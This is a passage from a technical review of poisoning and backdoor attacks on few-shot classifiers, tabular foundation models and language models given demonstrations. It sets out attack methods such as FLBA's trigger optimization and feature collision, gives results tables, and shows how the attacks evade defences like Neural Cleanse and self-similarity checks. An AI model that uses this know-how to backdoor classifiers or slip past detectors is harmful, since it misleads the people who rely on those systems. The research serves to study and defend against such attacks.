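Knowing the public weights may not be enough for an attacker if the user's method changes the features. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the surrogate and one of the targets had identical weights, yet turning off the scaling step raised accuracy after ASP from 3.6% to 32.7%. An attack computed on unmodified CLIP features could similarly weaken against a user who fine-tunes the image encoder. It should transfer better between methods that leave the encoder frozen, because the altered images have the same features under each of them.

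How well these attacks transfer in practice is an open question. In October 2025, Lai and colleagues described the robustness of CLIP-based few-shot methods to poisoning as underexplored. Their study measures provable guarantees, not the accuracy lost to a particular attack.

### Newer learners that work on tables

Recent measurements of attacks made without knowledge of the model come mainly from tabular foundation models, which classify rows of a table instead of images. Like SNAIL, these models take in labelled examples and a query together. Their support set, called the context, often contains hundreds or thousands of rows, so the tasks are not few-shot in the usual sense. The results still show what happens when an attacker alters the examples that a recent pretrained model learns from at test time.

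Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested a simple attack on two such models, TabICL and TabPFN. The attacker chooses a row that the model will later classify and overwrites a random context row with an exact copy of it, but with the wrong label. The attacker needs no gradients or knowledge of the model, but must know the query in advance. Across 30 two-class datasets, a single copy reversed 53% of TabICL's previously correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed almost all of them, in contexts of 432 to 2,400 rows.

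The wrong label caused the effect, since copies with the correct label reversed almost no predictions. Accuracy on other rows hardly changed, so a user checking overall performance would be unlikely to notice the attack. But it is easy to detect by searching the context for duplicates of the query.

In TabICL, the false copy affects the query's features, because the model uses the context to compute them. Alparslan found that these features turned towards the average of the wrong class. The false copy can do little to the average of its class, since it is one row among many. A poisoned image in Prototypical Networks instead moves the class's prototype and leaves the query's features unchanged.

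Causing general failure takes many more altered rows. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) gave TabPFN and TabICL 2,000 labelled records of network traffic and relabelled some of the malicious ones as harmless. On one dataset, both models still classified more than 99% of test records correctly at a poisoning rate of 10%. At 20%, TabPFN's accuracy was 98.9% and TabICL's was 88.2%, though TabICL's accuracy varied widely between runs.

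They also tested an attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled records entered the context. Filling up to 20% of the context with records close to the opposite class caused no systematic loss of accuracy. The search by Agarwal and colleagues, described earlier, lowered accuracy far more using only genuine examples, but that attacker controlled the whole support set and tested each candidate's effect on accuracy. The attacker in the traffic experiment controlled at most a fifth of 2,000 records and chose them by a fixed rule, without measuring their effect.

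## Can poisoned support images plant a hidden trigger?

Poisoned support images can give a few-shot classifier a backdoor. The classifier then works almost normally on ordinary test images, but it assigns any image carrying a certain pattern (the trigger) to a particular class (the target class), both chosen by the attacker. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, planted backdoors by slightly altering all 25 support images of 5-way 5-shot tasks. Older backdoor methods had worked poorly with so few examples.

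The attacks described so far make clean queries fail, so the attacker doesn't have to modify test images. With a backdoor, the attacker must add the trigger to each image they want misclassified, but they can choose when errors happen and what the wrong label is. A user who tests the classifier on clean images may not notice the attack.

Success is also measured differently, by the trigger success rate, which is the share of images carrying the trigger that the classifier assigns to the target class. In a 5-way task, this rate is about 20% even without an attack, because the classifier assigns about one image in five to that class.

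### Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, divides backdoor attacks by how the attacker labels the poisoned examples. In a dirty-label attack, the labels are wrong. For example, if the target class is "bowl", the attacker might add the trigger to a photograph of a wolf and label it "bowl". Nothing else in the picture suggests a bowl, so the classifier has to associate the trigger with the label, but anyone who looks at the picture can see that the label is wrong.

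In a clean-label attack, every label is correct and the attacker changes only pixels. The small-perturbation attacks in earlier sections are also clean-label attacks. Planting a trigger this way is harder because a poisoned example already fits its label, so a model can learn the label without relying on the trigger (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*). Many effective clean-label attacks therefore optimize their changes against a model, although *Checkerboard* (2026) calculates its trigger from a formula, without a model or any data.

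### Why older methods struggle with five images per class

Simple backdoors work very well with larger training sets. *Diversity Matters* (2026) reports an average trigger success rate of 96.3% for two old dirty-label methods, BadNets and Blended, on three image datasets. The attacker poisoned a very small share of the images, choosing ones that covered varied features.

Liu and colleagues tried six existing methods on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks. Four of them use wrong labels. BadNet pastes a patch onto the image, Blended overlays a second picture, Refool adds a reflection, and WaNet warps the image slightly. The other two, Label-Consistent and TUAP, keep the labels correct but leave a visible trigger in the support images. The full comparison also includes HTBA, which hides the trigger, and the researchers' own attack, FLBA.

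The experiments covered MAML and Prototypical Networks, both discussed in earlier sections, and Baseline++, which trains a new final layer on the support set. Each cell in the table gives the trigger success rate, then accuracy on clean queries, both in percent.

| Method | Labels | Baseline++ | MAML | Prototypical Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Correct | 19.2 / 71.4 | 18.1 / 65.2 | 17.3 / 69.9 |
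| BadNet | Wrong | 36.2 / 64.4 | 50.4 / 53.6 | 20.6 / 49.9 |
| Blended | Wrong | 52.3 / 62.9 | 65.6 / 54.3 | 21.1 / 50.5 |
| Refool | Wrong | 69.8 / 65.3 | 50.4 / 54.1 | 17.1 / 51.1 |
| WaNet | Wrong | 59.7 / 46.2 | 44.0 / 54.0 | 20.7 / 26.3 |
| Label-Consistent | Correct | 14.5 / 55.1 | 26.4 / 62.3 | Not tested |
| TUAP | Correct | 34.8 / 64.9 | 77.1 / 58.6 | Not tested |
| HTBA | Correct | 26.8 / 59.3 | 21.7 / 56.5 | Not tested |
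| FLBA | Correct | 89.1 / 65.5 | 81.2 / 63.6 | 60.1 / 61.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the older methods fail because none combines a high trigger success rate with normal accuracy. That is fair for most of them, but TUAP came within about four points of FLBA's success rate on MAML, and Refool reached a 69.8% success rate on Baseline++ with almost the same clean accuracy as FLBA.

The backdoor failed completely only on Prototypical Networks, where the trigger had no measurable effect. The four dirty-label methods still cut clean accuracy by about 20 points or more. A small support set makes it easier to damage a classifier but harder to plant a trigger in it. A few bad images can shift an average of five enough to cause general errors, but a backdoor also requires the classifier to treat images with and without the trigger differently.

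Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to overfitting. The older triggers barely change an image's features, so poisoned and clean images lie close together and the classifier can't learn to separate them from a handful of examples. It fits the clean features and doesn't learn the trigger when few images are poisoned, but poisoning many makes it fit the trigger and get worse at recognizing clean images.

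A made-up case with two features shows the trade-off. The first feature is 0 for class A's images and 4 for class B's. The second is 0 for clean images and 2 for triggered ones. The attacker replaces some of A's five support images with triggered images of B, labelled A.

- With one replacement, A's prototype lies at (0.8, 0.4). A triggered image of B, at (4, 2), is at squared distance 12.8 from A's prototype and 4 from B's, so the trigger fails.
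- With three, A's prototype lies at (2.4, 1.2). The squared distances are now 3.2 and 4, and the trigger works. But the boundary for clean images has moved from 2 to 2.75, so the classifier mislabels B's queries in between.

If the trigger raised the second feature by 6 instead of 2, one replacement would be enough, and the boundary would move only to about 2.18. A trigger with a large effect on the features avoids most of the trade-off.

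Triggers can also fail outside few-shot learning. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the BadNet attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on models that outline objects in videos. Clean and triggered examples pushed the model's weights in nearly the same direction during training. The shortage of examples may therefore be only part of the problem that Liu and colleagues found.

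Crude poisoning is also easier to see in a small support set. One mislabelled image per class is 20% of a 5-shot support set, and a user looking through the 25 images of a five-class set will probably notice a wolf labelled as a bowl or the same odd patch on several images.

### How FLBA hides its trigger

FLBA, short for Few-shot Learning Backdoor Attack, begins by designing a trigger that changes the features as much as possible. Let τ(x) be image x with the trigger pasted on, and let d be the cosine distance between two feature vectors. The attacker looks for the trigger that maximizes

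Σ d(φ(x), φ(τ(x))), summed over the support images or another set of images

In the main experiments, the trigger is a 16 × 16 patch on an 84 × 84 image, covering 3.6% of it. The patch is visible, but it appears only on test images, because the attacker doesn't paste it onto the support images. Instead, the attacker gives each support image a small perturbation δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and ε = 8/255. For images of the target class, δ minimizes

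d(φ(x + δ), φ(τ(x))) + λ₁ · d(φ(x + δ), φ(x))

The first term pulls the image's features towards those of its triggered version, and the second keeps them near the originals to protect clean accuracy. For images of the other classes, δ pushes the features away from the trigger by maximizing

d(φ(x + δ), φ(τ(x))) − λ₂ · d(φ(x + δ), φ(x))

The classifier then learns from correctly labelled images with no visible patch. The target-class images have been shifted closer to the trigger's features and all others further from them, so a test image with the real patch looks most like the target class. Unlike the joint attacks described earlier, FLBA needs gradients only through the feature extractor φ, not the adaptation procedure g.

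The two-feature example shows why the attack alters both groups of images. Suppose A is the target class and perturbations can shift the second feature by at most 1. If the attacker shifts only A's images, to (0, 1), the trigger must raise the second feature by more than 8.5 for the classifier to assign a triggered image of B to A. If the attacker shifts only B's images, to (4, −1), the trigger must raise it by more than 7.5. If the attacker shifts both groups, the trigger must raise it by more than 4, and the boundary for clean images stays at 2 on the first feature.

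The results on Baseline++ follow the same order. The trigger success rate was 54.0% when only the target class was altered, 73.8% when only the other classes were altered, and 89.1% when all the images were altered. The second rate is higher than the first partly because the other four classes contain 20 of the 25 images. Someone who can supply images for only one class, as in the face-enrolment case, would be limited to a success rate of about 54%.

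Success also rose with trigger size, from 36.6% with a 6 × 6 patch to 99.1% with a 26 × 26 patch, while BadNet's success rose by less than five percentage points over the same range.

### Other classifiers and unknown feature extractors

Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on six more few-shot methods and on CLIP's image encoders, all with miniImageNet. They also tested Baseline++ on tieredImageNet, a larger subset of ImageNet with 608 classes. The table shows selected results, in percent.

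| Classifier or encoder | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKD (fine-tuning) | 66.4 | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| R2D2 (ridge regression) | 73.7 | 61.1 | 87.3 |
| LEO (meta-learning) | 69.3 | 53.9 | 79.3 |
| RENet (metric) | 69.1 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Baseline++ on tieredImageNet | 75.1 | 66.3 | 99.2 |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 encoder | Not given | 91.1 | 81.8 |
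| CLIP, ViT-B/32 encoder | Not given | 95.4 | 99.9 |

The backdoor worked on every method, but some classifiers became less accurate on clean images. LEO's accuracy fell by 15 points and R2D2's by almost 13. These losses could still go unnoticed, because a user who never sees the unpoisoned classifier has no baseline for comparison.

CLIP is the most worrying case because so many current few-shot classifiers use it. Liu and colleagues suggest that CLIP separates the classes so well that an optimized trigger can move an image far from all the normal images.

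These results depend on the attacker having the same feature extractor as the victim. When Liu and colleagues computed the poison on one network and tested it on another, trigger success averaged about 20%, no higher than without an attack. Computing the poison on several networks together raised the rate to just over 40%. Keeping the extractor secret offers considerable protection, as it does against ordinary support-set poisoning.

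*Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Meta-Learned Few-Shot Classifiers* (Kato, Takahashi and Suzuki, 2022) describes a backdoor attack through the support set and reports that it is effective on MAML. Kato and colleagues credit Oldewage and colleagues with a brief earlier test under limited conditions. Liu and colleagues present their later study as the first on this subject, but its new contributions are the comparison of methods and an attack that works on many kinds of classifier.

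### Tests against defences

FLBA remained effective against all three kinds of defence that Liu and colleagues tried. The first was further training on clean images, which is meant to remove a network's backdoor. After ten rounds, trigger success was still above 80% with clean versions of the original support images and 77.5% with images from another dataset. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so training on them may do little to change how the classifier responds to the trigger's features. The test with clean support images is unrealistic, since a user who had them could build a new classifier from them.

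Changing brightness, contrast, saturation or hue lowered trigger success by at most about one percentage point, from 92.7%. These adjustments leave the patch intact, so cropping or covering part of the image would have been a harder test for the attack.

The third defence, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that sends images to one class and scores how unusual that class is. A score above 2 indicates a backdoor. BadNet scored 4.64, Blended 3.04 and Refool 2.25, but WaNet scored only 1.04 and FLBA 0.67. Unlike detection by self-similarity, none of the three defences compares the support images with one another.

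A backdoor can also be in the pretrained model already, though Liu and colleagues assume that model is clean. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a backdoor that stays inactive until the user adapts the model to a task. After adaptation, the trigger worked close to 99% of the time. Neural Cleanse had not flagged any of the six poisoned models before adaptation. *Adapting Few-Shot Classification via In-Process Defense* (2024) tries to disrupt backdoors of this kind by adjusting feature extraction to each task. But the method derives its adjustments from the support set, whose images a support-set attacker would alter.

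### More examples can help the attacker

Later studies of related systems also found that backdoors become easier to plant as the number of examples grows. Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, attacked medical image classifiers that adapt through prompt learning. In their scenario, a dishonest service provider trains the prompt for a hospital, so the attacker controls more than the support images. On a set of tissue images with nine classes, trigger success rose unevenly with K:

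| Images per class (K) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger success rate | 0.8% | 53.5% | 61.3% | 93.8% | 88.7% | 99.9% |

The figure for K = 2 offers limited reassurance, because the attack may have failed for lack of poisoned images. Hanif and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 5%, which is less than one image out of 18. Liu and colleagues altered the whole support set and reached a success rate of 77.1% with a single image per class. Their success rate also increased with K, but levelled off above K = 15.

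*SABRE-FL* (2025) found a similar increase in federated prompt learning, where several participants tune a shared prompt without exchanging their data. With 16 images per class, the trigger worked more than 85% of the time on some datasets. The study attributes this to stronger memorization of the poisoned examples.

Prototypes can still make a backdoor harder to plant when data are plentiful. In *BAPFL*, Zeng, Lou and colleagues (2025) studied federated learning in which participants share class prototypes instead of whole models. An ordinary backdoor succeeded only 10% to 20% of the time on handwritten digits, compared with over 80% when participants shared whole models. They then designed an attack that pushes the shared prototypes away from triggered images and optimizes a separate trigger for each target class, which raised success by 35% to 75%. As in FLBA, the attacker had to both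 move the clean classes away from the trigger and choose an effective trigger.

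## Is episodic training itself the cause of the weakness?

Most of the few-shot classifiers in these attack studies were trained on episodes, which could be why they are fragile. Meta-training optimizes a model to change its predictions substantially in response to a handful of examples, and the support sets used in training are clean and correctly labelled. But the cause could also be the scarcity of examples, since any classifier built from a few untrusted examples may be fragile regardless of its earlier training.

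If episodic training causes the weakness, classifiers trained without episodes should lose clearly less accuracy under the same attack than episodically trained ones. If the cause is instead the scarcity of support examples, both should lose about the same amount, and every kind of classifier should become less vulnerable as its support set grows.

A controlled test would change only whether training used episodes, and keep the network, training images, support images and attack the same. None of the studies discussed here does this. They can show that a classifier trained without episodes is fragile, but not how much fragility episodic training adds.

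One experiment by Oldewage and colleagues, described earlier, points towards scarcity rather than episodic training as the cause. With its scaling step turned off, Simple CNAPs consisted of a frozen network, trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, plus class averages and covariances, which need no training. ASP still cut its ImageNet accuracy by more than half.

### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced feature collision, the PoisonFrog attack described earlier. To make a classifier give a test image z the label of a training image x, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes

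‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖² + β‖δ‖²

The first term moves the altered image's features towards those of z. The second keeps the image looking like x, so its label stays correct. β sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that reduces the feature distance to z and a step that pulls the pixels back towards x.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. They froze everything except the final layer, which they trained to tell dogs from fish using 900 images of each plus one altered image. They repeated the experiment with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and the classifier mislabelled the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Its accuracy on the other test images hardly changed. The attack still succeeded every time when it could change each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels. An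 earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

This classifier wasn't trained on episodes, but it wasn't few-shot either, since it learned from 1,801 examples. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the perfect success rate to the final layer having more trainable weights (2,048) than examples, which lets it fit every training image, including the altered one. They don't expect a 100% success rate in general. When they retrained all the layers of a different network, the attack became much harder, because retraining changed the early layers so that the altered image's features returned to their proper class. The attack then needed about 50 altered images to reach success rates of up to 60%.

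Prototypes respond differently, because they can't bend to fit one example. Suppose T of the K images in the wrong class collide exactly with z, and the other K − T still average to the old prototype. If z was at distance D from that prototype, it is now at distance

(1 − T/K) · D

from the new one. A query at distance 2 from its own prototype and 4 from the wrong one is misclassified once T is more than half of K. That takes three images out of five, or 451 out of 900. The single altered image that always defeated the linear layer would therefore do nothing to a prototype over 900 images. Having few examples makes both kinds of classifier cheap to attack, but a flexible classifier can be cheap to attack even when it has many.

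Feature collision also depends on knowing the feature extractor. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes it as reliable when the attacker has the victim's model and harder when the attacker's extractor differs from the victim's. Attacks on few-shot classifiers later showed the same limit.

### Undefended classifiers on CLIP and DINOv2

Wang and colleagues applied feature collision to few-shot classifiers built on frozen features from two modern pretrained networks. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, and Meta's DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images. Neither was trained on N-way K-shot episodes. The researchers used a prototype classifier and a linear classifier, the same kind of final layer that Shafahi and colleagues attacked. The tasks ranged from 5-way 5-shot to 15-way 15-shot and came from CUB, tieredImageNet and CIFAR-FS, a few-shot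 dataset of small photographs.

The attacker knew the test image and could alter T support images in every class. In the wrong classes, the attacker made T images collide with the test image. In the correct class, the method depended on the classifier:

- For the prototype classifier, the attacker searched for an image whose features were as far as possible from the test image's and put it in place of T support images.
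- For the linear classifier, the attacker replaced T support images with pictures of another class and kept the original label.

In a weaker version of the attack, the attacker could alter only T images in total, all from the wrong class nearest to the test image.

Wang and colleagues conclude that neither classifier is robust and that both tolerate only a small number of poisoned images. They report the two classifiers' accuracies only as curves, but state that both got fewer test images right under this one attack than FCert, Wang and colleagues' own defence, provably gets right under any attack of the same size. They give numerical attack results only for FCert and a variant of it. In 15-way 15-shot tasks with bird photographs, FCert's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 53.6% when the attacker altered six images per class, and to zero with eight.

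Changing how the classifier adapts didn't help. Replacing the linear layer with a small neural network left it about as vulnerable to the attack, and so did fine-tuning CLIP or DINOv2 itself. The attack also worked on text, using features from Google's and OpenAI's commercial models.

These results show that a classifier can fail without episodic training, but not that it fails as easily as an episodically trained one. Wang and colleagues set β to zero, which removed any limit on how much an image could change, and an attacker who can replace most of a class with arbitrary pictures will defeat almost any learner. The attacks on MAML and Prototypical Networks used small perturbations and had to work on unknown queries, so the losses aren't comparable. Wang and colleagues also show a test image that was classified as a "cat" after an invisible change to a single support image, but one example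 doesn't show how often this happens.

Liu and colleagues tested backdoor attacks with small perturbations on classifiers trained with and without episodes. Their trigger succeeded more often on Baseline++, which learns its features through ordinary training, than on MAML or Prototypical Networks, which are trained episodically. If episodic training caused the weakness, the trigger should have succeeded less often on Baseline++, although the classifiers also differed in how they adapted.

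### Failures with unaltered photographs

If scarcity is the cause, an unlucky choice of genuine examples should also be able to ruin a classifier. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with the greedy search described earlier, which looks for the support images that give the lowest accuracy and changes no pixels. They chose from 400 candidate photographs per class and measured accuracy on 200 others. The datasets were miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS and FC100. CIFAR-FS and FC100 both come from CIFAR-100, but FC100's training and test classes are less similar in meaning.

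The six learners were MAML, Meta-Curvature (a relative of MAML), Prototypical Networks, R2D2 and two versions of MetaOptNet. The table gives percentage accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks, first with the worst support images found and then with random ones.

| Learner | CIFAR-FS | FC100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 13.9 / 70.5 | 7.5 / 43.6 | 10.2 / 57.7 |
| Meta-Curvature | 9.3 / 70.2 | 5.2 / 47.1 | 5.8 / 60.5 |
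| Prototypical Networks | 18.3 / 80.1 | 5.6 / 50.5 | 9.5 / 70.6 |
| R2D2 | 14.7 / 82.3 | 6.7 / 54.4 | 12.0 / 72.0 |
| MetaOptNet, ridge regression | 16.8 / 84.2 | 6.0 / 53.2 | 9.8 / 74.8 |
| MetaOptNet, support vector machine | 14.9 / 84.0 | 5.8 / 54.5 | 9.5 / 75.5 |

Every worst case is below the 20% expected from random guessing. With one image per class, the worst accuracies were even lower, at 4% to 8% for every learner and dataset. With ten images per class, they rose to between 17% and 32% on CIFAR-FS but mostly stayed below 20% on the other two datasets. Larger support sets were therefore somewhat safer, as the scarcity explanation predicts, even though the search chose every image in them.

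The harmful images were mostly ordinary. Agarwal and colleagues looked for mislabelled or strange pictures and found only a few doubtful ones, such as a greyscale photograph. In one CIFAR-FS task, 3,335 of the 3,991 support sets the search tried gave less than 50% accuracy. That share overstates how common bad sets are, because most of the sets tried already included harmful images that the search had fixed for some classes. With one random image per class, MetaOptNet averaged about 71% accuracy.

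All six learners had trained on episodes, so the table alone can't separate the two explanations. A footnote in the study reports that in one test task, MetaOptNet's accuracy was 2.9% with the worst single image per class, while an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same features with all 400 candidates per class reached 94.3%. The features from episodic training were thus good enough to separate the new classes, and the failure came from having only one badly chosen example of each. However, the comparison changes both the number of examples and how they were chosen, and it doesn't include features from ordinary training.

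### Why separable classes can still defeat a few-shot classifier

Having few labelled examples can cause errors without an attacker or a particular kind of training, as a calculation shows. Suppose two classes form round clouds in a space of 2,560 dimensions, the number of features MetaOptNet uses. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 10 apart. A classifier that knew both centres would put the boundary 5 standard deviations from each and mislabel about three queries in ten million.

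A prototype classifier has to estimate the centres from examples. In so many dimensions, small deviations add up, and a typical example lies about √2,560, or 51, from the centre of its own class. That is five times the distance between the two centres. The expected error rates with random examples are:

| Examples per class (K) | Queries mislabelled |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 400 | About one in a million |

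Real features vary mostly in far fewer directions than the calculation assumes, so real one-shot classifiers are more accurate than it predicts. But it does explain how the same features can give excellent accuracy with 400 examples and poor accuracy with one. An attacker who chooses the examples can reduce accuracy much more than random selection does.

Agarwal and colleagues prove a related guarantee for two such clouds with d dimensions and standard deviation σ. If each centre lies

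(d + √(2dt) + 2t) · σ

from the midpoint between them, a classifier built from one random example per class has a negligible error rate with probability at least (1 − e^−t)², for any t > 0. In the example above, this would require a distance of more than 2,560, compared with the actual 5. The condition is sufficient and probably much stricter than necessary, so the theorem doesn't prove that less separated classes are fragile. It does show why being separable, which is enough for a learner with plentiful data, may not be enough for a few-shot classifier.

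### Tabular models and their conventional rivals

The tabular foundation models TabPFN and TabICL are in effect trained on episodes, although they have no phase called meta-training. They learn mainly from a large number of synthetic tables, predicting some rows of each from other, labelled rows. This makes them a poor test of whether episodic training causes the weakness. The more useful evidence comes from three conventional models that Alparslan trained on the same poisoned rows.

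The attack, described earlier, used one mislabelled copy of the row to be misclassified. The table shows the share of previously correct predictions it reversed, averaged over 30 datasets.

| Model | Pretraining on many small tasks | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | No | 98.7% |
| TabPFN | Yes | 65% |
| TabICL | Yes | 53% |
| CatBoost | No | 52% |
| Logistic regression | No | 1.8% |

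The random forest and CatBoost, both built from decision trees, had not been trained on any other task, yet they were about as vulnerable as the pretrained models or more so. The poisoned data were equal in this comparison, but the models differed in much more than their training history. Alparslan also chose datasets on which TabPFN and TabICL perform well, so the figures can't be used to rank these types of model in general.

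The differences probably reflect how closely each model follows a single nearby example. In a standard random forest, any given row appears in the training samples of about 63% of the trees. A fully grown tree usually reproduces the label of a row it has seen, so one false copy can win a majority of the votes. Logistic regression fits one flat boundary to all the rows, so a single row among hundreds barely moves it. Logistic regression was also the least accurate of the five models on clean data.

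TabPFN lies between these extremes. It predicts by a weighted vote of the labelled rows, and Alparslan could read the weights directly. When one false copy reversed a prediction, it held only 31% of the vote on average. But it also raised the share held by genuine rows of the wrong class to 45%, about four times what it was before the attack. With three copies, the copies alone held 72%.

When the context already contained a row with its correct label, no single false copy of that row reversed the prediction. This fits the scarcity explanation if scarcity means too few correctly labeled examples near the query, which can happen even in a table with 2,000 rows.

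The experiments by Nassiri and colleagues are less informative. False labels and hidden triggers did not affect their conventional model, XGBoost, but they had trained it on clean data for those tests. When the attacker could only choose among genuine records, they gave XGBoost the same rows as the other models, and all of them kept at least 99% accuracy. But both datasets were so easy to classify that lowering accuracy would have been difficult.

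### Language models with a few demonstrations

A language model can also classify from labelled examples in its input. It is trained mainly to predict text. Some of that text contains lists of examples, but the training is not a series of N-way K-shot tasks.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight classification tasks. Accuracy was 69.5% without demonstrations and 79.3% with eight correct ones. When all eight had systematically wrong labels, it fell to 52.8%. Wrong demonstrations were therefore worse than none, but the model still got over half the answers right. A prototype classifier whose labels were all wrong would get nearly everything wrong, because its only information about the classes comes from its support set.

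A model's vulnerability seems to depend on its prior knowledge. In recognizing duplicate questions, the model scored 40.6% without demonstrations. Correctly labelled demonstrations raised this to 78.4%, and wrongly labelled ones still raised it to 71.6%, perhaps because even wrong labels showed what kind of answer the task required. CLIP-based classifiers that keep a text-based component may have some of the same protection, since altering the support images doesn't change the class names.

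Correctly labelled examples can also do harm. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the text of demonstrations and gave each one the correct answer for its new wording. Accuracy still dropped substantially on sentiment classification, logical reasoning and mathematical word problems. The drop was larger with smaller models, harder tasks and a larger share of altered examples. Agarwal and colleagues found a closely similar effect with photographs, in models trained very differently.

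Deliberate attacks on demonstrations have had modest effects on average accuracy in some tests. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes ICLPoison, which makes small text changes to disturb a model's internal state. It lowered accuracy by up to 10% in tests that included GPT-4, a model now several generations old. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) poisoned the demonstrations used to judge sentiment in health-related tweets. Accuracy was 33% with clean demonstrations and 37% with poisoned ones. Guessing among the three possible labels would achieve about the same accuracy, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of poisoning.

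### What episodic training may still add

The small number of examples explains more of this evidence than episodic training does. A few bad examples caused serious errors in classifiers on frozen features, decision trees and language models, none of which had been meta-trained. The number of examples isn't the only factor, since one false row could cause errors in a random forest trained on hundreds of others. Vulnerability also depends on how closely the classifier follows individual examples and what other information it has about the classes.

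Episodic training could still make the problem worse by teaching a model to rely on its support set. If every training episode contains only clean examples, the model gains nothing by ignoring one that looks out of place. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) hints at this effect. On a reasoning task with "yes" and "no" swapped, an ordinary language model struggled severely to follow demonstrations, while one fine-tuned with demonstrations in its input did much better. The fine-tuned model more readily followed labels that contradicted its prior knowledge, which would be a disadvantage if an attacker had supplied them. But a model fine-tuned without demonstrations also improved, so the fine-tuning itself must have taught the swapped answers, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning to rely on examples.

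The content of the episodes can change how fragile a model is, at least on the classes it was trained on. Agarwal and colleagues continued training their learners on episodes with the worst support images that the search could find. For MetaOptNet with a support vector machine on CIFAR-FS, worst-case accuracy on training classes rose from 9.7% to 93.5%, and the classes became more compact and further apart in the feature space. On new classes, however, worst-case accuracy went from 5.3% to 5.0%. R2D2 improved from 13.8% to 46.3% on training classes but only from 6.1% to 6.8% on new ones.

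This failure to carry over is hard to attribute to episodic training itself. Any feature extractor may organize the classes it was trained on more neatly than new ones, and CLIP's advantage could come from its broader training data. Comparing CLIP with a small network trained on 64 classes would therefore not separate the effect of episodic training from the effect of data.

The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train the same network twice on miniImageNet's 64 training classes, once on episodes and once as an ordinary 64-class classifier. They would then build prototype classifiers from both networks with the same support images and attack each with full knowledge of its weights and the same perturbation limit ε. Any consistent difference in the accuracy lost would measure how much episodic training adds to the weakness.

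## Can a defender detect a poisoned support set?

An obvious way to check a support set is to hold out one of a class's K images, build the classifier from the others, and see whether it labels the held-out image correctly. Tan and colleagues call this kind of agreement between images self-similarity, and they found that poisoned images show at least as much of it as clean ones. The table gives the percentage of held-out images that the classifier labelled correctly in 5-way 5-shot tasks, under the stronger versions of their two attacks.

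| Classifier and dataset | Clean images | Poisoned by PGD | Poisoned by Carlini–Wagner variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelationNet, miniImageNet | 69.7 | 73.6 | 81.5 |
| RelationNet, CUB | 83.4 | 94.7 | 91.9 |
| Cross-Attention Network, miniImageNet | 78.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Cross-Attention Network, CUB | 87.6 | 99.9 | 98.7 |
| Prototypical Networks, miniImageNet | 67.9 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Prototypical Networks, CUB | 84.3 | 99.8 | 98.1 |

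A user who rejected classes with low self-similarity would mostly reject clean ones. Rejecting classes with perfect self-similarity would also discard many clean ones. On CUB, the Cross-Attention Network would classify all five held-out images correctly for about half of all clean classes if its errors were independent (0.876⁵ ≈ 0.52).

The likely reason is that the attacker optimizes the K images together. In Prototypical Networks, the gradient the attacker uses to move the prototype is the same for every image of the class, so the attack pushes all K images in roughly the same direction. Suppose a class's five images lie at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and a rival prototype lies at 3. If the user holds out the image at 2, the other four average −0.5, so the held-out image is closer to the rival and the classifier mislabels it. The classifier gets the other four right, for a self-similarity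 of 80%. If the attacker then shifts all five images by −10, they stay as close to one another but are much further from the rival, so self-similarity rises to 100%. A clean query at 0 is now 10 from its own prototype and 3 from the rival, so the classifier mislabels it.

Oldewage and colleagues expected jointly optimized images to be hard to detect, but did not test this. Research on larger datasets gives some support for their expectation. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) placed poisoned examples close together, so a detector that flags points far from their nearest neighbours did not flag them. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a linear spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%, despite the detectors.

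Koh and colleagues needed a more complex method to evade detectors that measure distance from the class average, because a small share of poisoned data barely moves that average. An attacker who alters all K support images of a class doesn't face this limit, because the average is computed from those images.

Outlier detection can fail when poisoned images are a large minority of a class. In a CIFAR-10 test in *Witches' Brew* (2020), a filter discarded the 500 most unusual images, and on average 248 of them were poisoned. Discarding 500 images at random would be expected to remove 200 poisoned ones.

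Some filters need many examples to work. *From Theory to Practice* used one on 50,285 health-related posts. The filter scored each post by how far it lay along the direction in which the data varied most, and flagged the 873 posts with the highest scores. A rule that flags roughly the top 2% would flag about that many posts even if none were poisoned. The rule also doesn't work for a class of five images, because 2% of five is only a tenth of an image.

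### Filtering four images and holding out the fifth

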